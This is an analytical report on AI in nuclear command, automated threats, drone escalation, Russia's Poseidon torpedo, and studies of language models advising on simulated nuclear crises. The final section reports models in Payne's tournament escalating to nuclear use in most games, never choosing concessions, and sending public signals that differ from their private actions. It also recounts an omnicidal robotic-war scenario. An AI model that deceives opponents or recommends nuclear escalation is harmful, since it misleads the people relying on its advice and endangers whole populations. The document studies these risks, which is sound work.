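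In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, they feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave too little time to respond before an attack crippled the American command system.

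Even researchers who see benefits in nuclear AI mostly reject that step. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, think AI could strengthen many parts of deterrence but want human approval to be required for all targeting and use of nuclear weapons. Other critics fear hacking. In one scenario from war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. Speed is another worry. Automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a city would not recover from a nuclear strike as the market did from that crash.

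The Soviet Union's experience also counts against letting software judge an enemy's intentions. Its VRYAN program estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the 1983 scare, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, since surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them an order. Backup command posts and delegated authority address it without letting software decide whether to launch, though delegation creates the danger of an officer acting alone. An American system built to respond before fast-arriving missiles land might have to act on warning data, and would then lack Perimeter's most valuable safeguard, which is waiting for explosions.

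### Testing whether automated threats work

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten others. Threats against a nuclear-armed enemy are hard to make believable, because carrying them out invites destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way.

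Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat a human kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

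The first experiment, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public, each of whom saw one of the two explicit threats. Both had an effect. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by a further 12 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by 13 points. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, against 11 per cent when a human kept control.

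Participants in that experiment were told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out that wording. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its extra effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, is the most relevant because its participants were 117 members of Parliament. Each saw both explicit threats in random order.

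| Average response of MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated than when it was under human control, though they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or more accident-prone. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine nobody could bargain with, or thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

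*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The finding on credibility holds for the public but not for the MPs, who are closer to the people who would decide. The scenario also made the threat easier to believe, because in it British and American intelligence confirmed that the automatic system was on. A real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy, because it could secretly keep an off switch and deny having one. The results show why leaders might be tempted to automate, though Schwartz and Horowitz expect most of them to resist.

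### What governments have promised

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's statement of nuclear policy, nevertheless promised to keep a person involved in every step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

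China followed in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026). Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, would not call this an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

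These four countries' pledges do not cover Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, though those governments may have given looser assurances. Russia's absence matters most because it has both the largest arsenal and Perimeter. But a Russian pledge might not require any change to Perimeter. If a crew in the bunker makes the final choice, Russia could say that a human already controls the decision.

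The American text is also broader than the sentence shared with China. It covers actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, so it partly covers warning and analysis. The shared sentence covers only the decision itself, so a leader who launched because an AI had wrongly reported an attack would have kept that promise. Neither text forbids AI in warning, targeting, planning or advice. McGuire thinks banning AI throughout nuclear command would be a serious mistake, because he expects AI to help greatly with early warning and detection.

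The pledges also do not cover attacks on missiles before launch, which American planners call "left of launch" operations. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term to a 2014 memo on missile defence and applies it to cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers. A conventional strike on a nuclear missile is not a use of nuclear weapons, so an AI could recommend one, or select the target, without breaching a promise about nuclear use. The country under attack might see the strike as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

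AI is already used in the forecasting that such operations could rely on. In 2023 Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million US Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions with one of its products, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. This overall rate is weak evidence of how the software would perform on something as rare as preparations for a nuclear strike. The company says its analysis has also calmed a crisis, by showing that activity at Pakistani bases during a flare-up with India was not nuclear escalation, though it might have looked like it.

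The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants the United States and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command. Jiang wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the phrase to justify different amounts of automation. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control, and the United States used its account to announce a channel for reporting incidents involving "super intelligence". Neither measure came with verification or enforcement.

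### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

AI seems to play only a modest part in the American launch chain itself. In a June 2026 interview, Scharre and Depp, two analysts who have written on AI and nuclear stability, said that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the department was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had already used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

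Promises of human control are less reassuring than they sound, because leaders in a nuclear crisis would also rely on conventional intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the worst risks may come from that intelligence. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, distinguishes the authority to direct nuclear forces from the hardware and software that support it. A pledge can leave the authority with a person while AI changes what that person believes and how quickly they must act.

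The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) also raises the question of what human control amounts to when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. It recommends fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of whether nuclear and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Those assumptions may not hold for AI, so reviewers would first need to find out where each country is using it.

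The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) recommends more specific controls for AI close to nuclear systems: stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, logs that investigators can audit, and tests of how people behave when they work with the software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for international agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. Audit logs are useful only if investigators survive the mistake. Tests of human behaviour may be the most useful of these measures, since they could show whether officers overrule a machine that gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

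## Robotic armed forces that escalate faster than people can stop them

The promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons do not cover conventional forces, and a war between nuclear powers could easily begin with conventional fighting. If much of the fighting force were robots that retaliated automatically, a border clash could become a large war before anyone had decided to fight one.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war of this kind. The paper is a set of short scenarios for readers who accept that AI might kill almost everyone but cannot see how. Critch and Tsimerman present the scenarios as possibilities to avoid and do not assign them probabilities.

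### The red-line scenario

In this scenario, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, countries trade less, and governments come to see each other as expendable. Armies replace soldiers with drones on the grounds that fewer people will die. People steer the drones remotely at first, but AI is better at coordinating large numbers of them and ends up running fleets of tens of millions along disputed borders.

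Leaders can now write their red lines, the acts they have said they will not tolerate, into the software that controls their robotic forces. They tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. When one side crosses a line, the other side's fleet immediately attacks with too much force. That attack crosses a more serious line and triggers a larger reply, and the exchange keeps escalating. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it difficult and fear looking weak. The machines keep fighting until the war has killed almost everyone.

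Nothing malfunctions in this story. The disaster comes from two sets of rules that nobody had tried out against each other.

The economic opening matters least, because countries that traded heavily still went to war in 1914, and automatic military responses would escalate between trading partners too. The military premise is already partly true. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator. They also cite a UN report suggesting that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own. But these are single weapons under human commanders, and no government is known to have let software decide to widen a war.

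Leaders are less likely to bind themselves to exact red lines. An automatic threat can frighten an opponent, an effect Schwartz and Horowitz tested on British members of Parliament. But leaders often keep their red lines vague so they can decide later whether a violation is worth a war. Software needs a precise threshold, and an opponent who discovered it could operate just below it. Automation is more likely to spread from narrow tasks where people are too slow. Dozens of navies already have guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically, and a commander could extend automatic fire from the missile to the ship that launched it, and then to the ship's port.

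### When every reply is larger than the last

A small example, with invented numbers, shows what the rules would do. Ten drones from one country attack a border post in another. Both countries have programmed their fleets to answer any strike with twice as many drones, one minute later. The number of drones in the nth reply is

10 × 2ⁿ.

The tenth reply involves 10,240 drones and the twentieth about 10.5 million. The whole exchange takes twenty minutes, so the two presidents would be too late to stop it if they needed half an hour to reach each other by telephone.

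If each fleet has to wait an hour before replying, the formula stays the same. Unless someone intervenes, the twentieth reply is just as large and arrives after twenty hours, so the delay helps only if people use it to stop the exchange. If they have a 20 per cent chance of doing so during each wait, the chance of reaching the twentieth reply falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, but the rare exchanges that get that far are enormous. If a stopped exchange counts as zero, the average size of the nth reply is 10 × 1.6ⁿ, which still grows. When each reply is double the last, the average falls only if people have a better than even chance of stopping the exchange at every step.

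A cap on the reply works differently, and its effect depends on what it limits.

| Rule for replying | Drones in twentieth reply | Drones sent in total | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double, after one minute | 10.5 million | 21 million | 20 minutes |
| Double, after one hour, nobody intervenes | 10.5 million | 21 million | 20 hours |
| Double, but never more than 1,000, after one minute | 1,000 | 15,270 | 20 minutes |
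| Half the strike received, after one minute | None | About 20 | A few minutes |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the attacks stop growing but continue at 1,000 drones a minute until stocks run out. The fighting dies away only if strikes shrink from one full round to the next. One country could bring this about alone, provided its leaders accepted taking heavier strikes than they launched. If the other country always triples the strikes it receives and this one answers with a quarter of what it receives, each full round multiplies the size of the strikes by 3 × ¼, or 0.75.

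Sensor errors can cause escalation even when neither government would see anything aggressive in its own software. If both sides intend to reply at 80 per cent of the strike they suffered, but their sensors overestimate every strike by half, each reply will be 1.2 times as large as the strike before it and the exchange will grow.

Real fleets would face limits that the formula leaves out. Drones take time to fly, strikes destroy some of the drones that would have been used to retaliate, and no country has ten million ready to launch. These limits would slow the escalation or end it early, but they would do so by using up the weapons.

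### What a halt would be in a war

A fast spiral of this kind happened in financial markets during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales and drove prices down until the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Buyers then came back, and prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour.

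The pause worked because everyone trading that contract used the same exchange, which could stop them all at the same moment, so nobody could use the five seconds to gain an advantage. Armies at war have no shared authority that could halt them all, and a country that paused alone would expose itself to the next attack.

The nearest equivalent is a ceasefire, which leaders have to negotiate at human speed. Two governments could agree in advance that their fleets would both stop for an hour after a certain number of exchanges, but each would have to trust the other's software without being able to inspect it. A government could also give its own fleet orders that expire, which would need no agreement. The fleet could answer one strike and then return to base unless a named officer renewed the order. This would put its side at a disadvantage if the enemy kept attacking, but it would guarantee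 that a person made a decision while the exchange was still small.

### How many people a drone war could kill

The weakest step in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario is the one from a cascade of drone battles to the death of almost everyone, which they cover in a single sentence. Fleets built to hold borders would mostly destroy other drones. To kill nearly everyone, the fleets would have to hunt civilians, including those in neutral countries, or wreck the systems that supply food and water, and they would need factories that kept working under attack. The scenario's self-sufficient robot economies could account for the factories, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why rules about territory would lead to the killing of whole populations.

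Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms alone could, in the near term, cause even a much smaller catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They use Anthony Aguirre's estimate that a small killer drone could cost $100. If half the drones failed, and delivering them doubled the price, an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. A state with nuclear weapons would therefore gain little destructive power by buying swarms, although a state without nuclear weapons might find drones easier to obtain than plutonium.

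For their other argument, about production, they cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, since Ukraine alone reported building more than a million drones in 2024. On Aguirre's assumptions, two million would be enough to kill a million people. The chapter concedes that civilian factories could reach that scale if they built nothing else.

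The production argument is much stronger against extinction. At the same two drones per person, killing all eight billion people would take 16 billion drones and cost $3.2 trillion. Governments spend roughly that much on their armed forces each year, so the price alone would not rule it out. But consumers bought about 5 million drones in 2020, and at that rate it would take 3,200 years to supply 16 billion. Fewer than half the drones would also reach their targets once people had taken shelter and armies had built defences.

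### From a drone war to a nuclear war

Drones could contribute to far more deaths by pushing a nuclear power to launch. Nuclear states deter one another largely through second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that autonomous weapons could destroy nuclear weapons, or the command posts and links that control them, especially quickly. An attacker might do this by accident, because some radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A drone fleet sent to disable an army's radars and communications could also cut a government off from its nuclear missiles.

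Russia's stated policy allows a nuclear response to such attacks. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons according to the 2024 version of that policy. One is an attack on critical facilities whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. Another is reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in a massive attack and crossed the Russian border.

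Ukraine came close to testing Russia's policy on using nuclear weapons on 1 June 2025, when Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The policy allowed its leaders to decide that the raid was not serious enough to justify a nuclear response, whereas software programmed with a red line might have treated the loss of the bombers as a clear violation.

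AI could also threaten second-strike forces by finding them. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because an enemy does not know where they are. Cheap naval drones might follow submarines for weeks, and software might pick out missile trucks in satellite images. A disarming attack would still have to be nearly perfect to succeed. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, it would sink all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A single Russian submarine that escaped could carry 16 missiles with at least four warheads each. Maas and colleagues also note the argument that AI will struggle to recognise mobile launchers because there are so few suitable training images.

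But a government might act on the fear that its submarines could be found. Its officers could not be sure whether drones near the submarines were only watching or preparing to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even the impression of such a capability could undermine deterrence, because states that expected to lose their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. This would bring back the danger of the Cold War false alarms and leave less time to notice an error.

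Escalation could also begin in a smaller war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides. An autonomous weapon that one great power supplied to a local force might misidentify its target and hit the other's ships or advisers. The paper breaks the risk into four factors: how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that produces pressure to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to relieve it.

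Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI is somewhat likely to make escalation from proxy wars more probable, though they accept that the increase may be small. The main evidence against them is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They attribute this to successful management of a high risk. Leaders had hours to decide, direct lines to each other and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines, and they could disown what their proxies did. Autonomous weapons could remove some of that time. Their explanation of the Cold War is plausible but hard to prove, because the record would look the same if the risk had been low. As with the false alarms, a run of peaceful outcomes cannot exclude a modest risk. If there were forty such wars and each had a 5 per cent chance of escalating, the chance that none would escalate is about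 13 per cent.

In their 2026 threat assessment, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), American intelligence agencies describe the most dangerous Russian threat to the United States as the war in Ukraine or a new conflict escalating into direct fighting and nuclear exchanges.

### Poseidon, Russia's nuclear underwater drone

The real weapon closest to a nuclear robot is Poseidon, an uncrewed Russian torpedo about 20 metres long with a nuclear warhead and its own small reactor. After release from a submarine, it would cross an ocean by itself. Vladimir Putin announced the project in 2018. According to the Associated Press (2025), Russian media say it would explode near a coast and cause a radioactive tsunami. Kristensen and colleagues describe its multi-megaton yield as a rumour.

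El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives Poseidon a range of up to 10,000 kilometres, a depth of about 1,000 metres and a speed of up to 100 knots. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg points out that no independent source has confirmed that speed, and the Chinese outlet ifeng, relaying the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives 60 to 70 knots. At 70 knots, or 130 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take more than three days to travel 10,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour, so Poseidon would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack from long range. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* cites the military analyst William Alberque, who considers it mainly a weapon of retaliation that Putin uses in practice to put pressure on the West. Experts disagree about whether its noise at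 high speed would make it detectable.

Poseidon's guidance is its least documented part. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so it would probably have to steer itself for days with little or no contact with its commanders. Cruise missiles also navigate autonomously. There is no good public evidence that Poseidon would choose its own target or decide whether to attack, so it may not meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted by Izvestia, says it could wait somewhere in the ocean and start its mission on receiving a signal. Human control would then depend on that signal being genuine, and on whether Russia could call the weapon back if the war ended while it was on its way.

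Underwater trials began in December 2018, and Russia apparently aborted a test in November 2022. The most important test came on 28 October 2025. Putin said a submarine had launched Poseidon and the weapon's reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time" (The Barents Observer, *Russia claims successful test of Poseidon nuclear-powered underwater drone*). He did not say where this happened or how far the weapon travelled. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has since said that Russia tested the system in 2025, which supports the claim that a test took place but not the claims about range and speed.

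Kristensen and colleagues did not believe Poseidon was operational as of March 2026. In May, Putin said work on it was in its final stage, according to the Russian channel TV Centre. Russia already has one submarine able to carry it, the Belgorod, and a second, the Khabarovsk, began its first sea trials in August (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). Experts quoted by Izvestia in October expected the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

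Russia reportedly plans about 30 Poseidon torpedoes. It already has roughly 4,400 warheads, so Poseidon would add little to the death toll of a full nuclear war. Its effect on attack warning could matter more. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, testified in 2025 that Russia's new delivery systems, if fielded, would "severely challenge" America's ability to detect and identify an attack. Infrared satellites and missile radars would not detect an approaching torpedo, and after an explosion off the coast, a president might not know which country was responsible.

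## Language models playing leaders in simulated nuclear crises

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, gives advice and can act through software. Unlike a robotic fleet programmed with red lines, it has no written rules that people can check to find out when it would recommend a nuclear strike, so researchers put it into an invented crisis and see what it chooses. The results matter even though several governments have promised to leave launch decisions to people, because a leader could still take an AI's advice without breaking that promise.

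The two most important tests produced very different results. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model chose to use them in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Both tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the tests themselves must account for much of the difference.

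### The first experiments, in 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. They still chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, and violent or nuclear moves were rare.

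The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that they vary with the scenario. The simulation included no nuclear option, so it cannot show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to launch.

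### Payne's tournament

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two simulated countries, Alpha and Beta, resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and better technology, while Beta has 347 warheads and a far larger army. Each model also received a sketch of the leader it was playing.

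On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight steps were concessions, ending in complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven ran from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The remaining ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was under consideration, through a tactical strike on one military target, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave the models a description of each step but not its numerical score.

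The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched a full strategic attack on the same turn, and a side that launched one alone could win.

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. In 16, a side reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat, which meant targeting the enemy's cities and demanding surrender. The models differed in how far they escalated.

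| Level reached, as a share of the model's 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes fought less hard, but the most accommodating option they chose was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their moves.

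After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but once it was choosing nuclear steps, it usually went further than it had announced.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory won.

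GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against its rivals. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games. The average level of Claude's and Gemini's moves barely changed.

A deadline removes two reasons for restraint, because on the last turn of a game a losing side has no time to recover and a side that strikes cannot be retaliated against. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It made a tactical strike and won. In a real war the enemy would still reply, so some of this behaviour is a sensible response to the game's artificial ending. But leaders do face deadlines, and a president with ten minutes to answer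 a missile warning might describe the situation to an AI in much the same terms.

The games with time limits also had more desperate scenarios. In one, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But he reports that in earlier runs without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

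He suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He thinks this training gave the model a high threshold for escalation without making escalation impossible, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

### What the 95 per cent includes

Payne added random accidents to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. Whenever a model chose one of the ten nuclear steps, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The opponent saw only the result. These accidents happened 46 times and affected 18 of the 21 games.

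Simulated accidents matter most for the figures on all-out war. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war, and in two of them an accident generated by the software escalated GPT-5.2's action to that level. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. In the second game, it had threatened more than it did for most of the match, and Gemini had concluded that it was bluffing. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war.

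The critical essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make a move more violent, and that the published totals include these accidents. The objection is fair, because the table above lists GPT-5.2 as reaching full nuclear war in 14 per cent of its appearances, although it never chose it.

The 95 per cent figure is harder to correct for accidents, because Payne doesn't report it without them. An accident could have pushed a game over the threshold by turning a forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike, or by provoking the other side into striking deliberately. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as aggression. But the models defended limited nuclear strikes in their explanations as a reasonable way to avoid defeat, so accidents are unlikely to account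 for most of the 20 games.

The threshold could also count a game as nuclear use when nobody had fired a weapon. It includes every move at or above the step for limited nuclear use, but two of the higher steps are described as a threat and a warning. Payne reports three occasions on which a side made a strategic threat before any nuclear use. If nobody fired a weapon in any of those games, actual use would fall to 17 games out of 21, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

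### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI published a much larger test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The rest were about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them. The team then varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that changed the pressure on it, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

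In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation, so averaging its answers would obscure the most dangerous ones.

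The rate of nuclear choices depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged across models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries' nuclear policies differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a model might also be repeating how English-language writing portrays North Korea, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

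Framing had a smaller effect. Some prompts added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five of a model's answers to an escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Some variation was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows random variation. But an official who asked such a system only once would not know that asking again might produce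 a different kind of answer.

Gemini often recommended no escalation in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate with arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. The fixed answer options may have exaggerated this. In a smaller check, the researchers let models reject every option and propose something else. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

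### Why the two studies look so different

| | Payne's tournament | Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in each crisis | About 16 for each side, on average | 1 |
| Opponent | A model that responds over many turns | None that responds |
| What a choice leads to | Territory gained or lost | Nothing further |
| Nuclear options | 10 of 30 | 2 of 5 |
| Unit behind the main figure | Games | Answers |

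The unit of counting explains a good deal. An average game in the tournament contained about 31 moves, counting both sides. Suppose that each move carried the benchmark's highest rate of nuclear use, 1.9 per cent, and that the moves were independent. The chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

or 45 per cent. A rate of only about 9 per cent per move would produce nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The tournament's real rate seems to have been in that region. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model made moves at or above the tactical threshold no more than 11 per cent of the time. Real moves are not independent, because one strike makes another more likely, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It does show how a model could avoid nuclear weapons on nine moves out of ten and still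 use them in almost every game.

That leaves a roughly fivefold gap in the rate per move, probably in part because a crisis builds up over time. Each benchmark question starts afresh, while a model in the tournament might face an opponent that had already been escalating for ten turns. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of models recommending military targets, also found that its measures of harm rose as the simulation went on in every model it tested.

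The tournament also had a winner, and its scoring favoured the side that escalated further, whereas the benchmark awarded no points. One tournament rule added to the incentive to escalate, because a threat against cities gained no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat until someone had used a tactical weapon.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the goals given to AI players affect whether they escalate. In its simulated crisis, two nuclear-armed countries have a border dispute. When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, and they did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory,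 ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs could invent their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference between the two designs mattered.

The size of the nuclear options might explain the gap. Payne offered a single tactical strike on a military target, which a losing side could choose as a small step beyond conventional war, whereas the benchmark's option was simply to use nuclear force. The share of nuclear options does not explain the gap, since they made up a third of Payne's ladder and two-fifths of the benchmark's choices.

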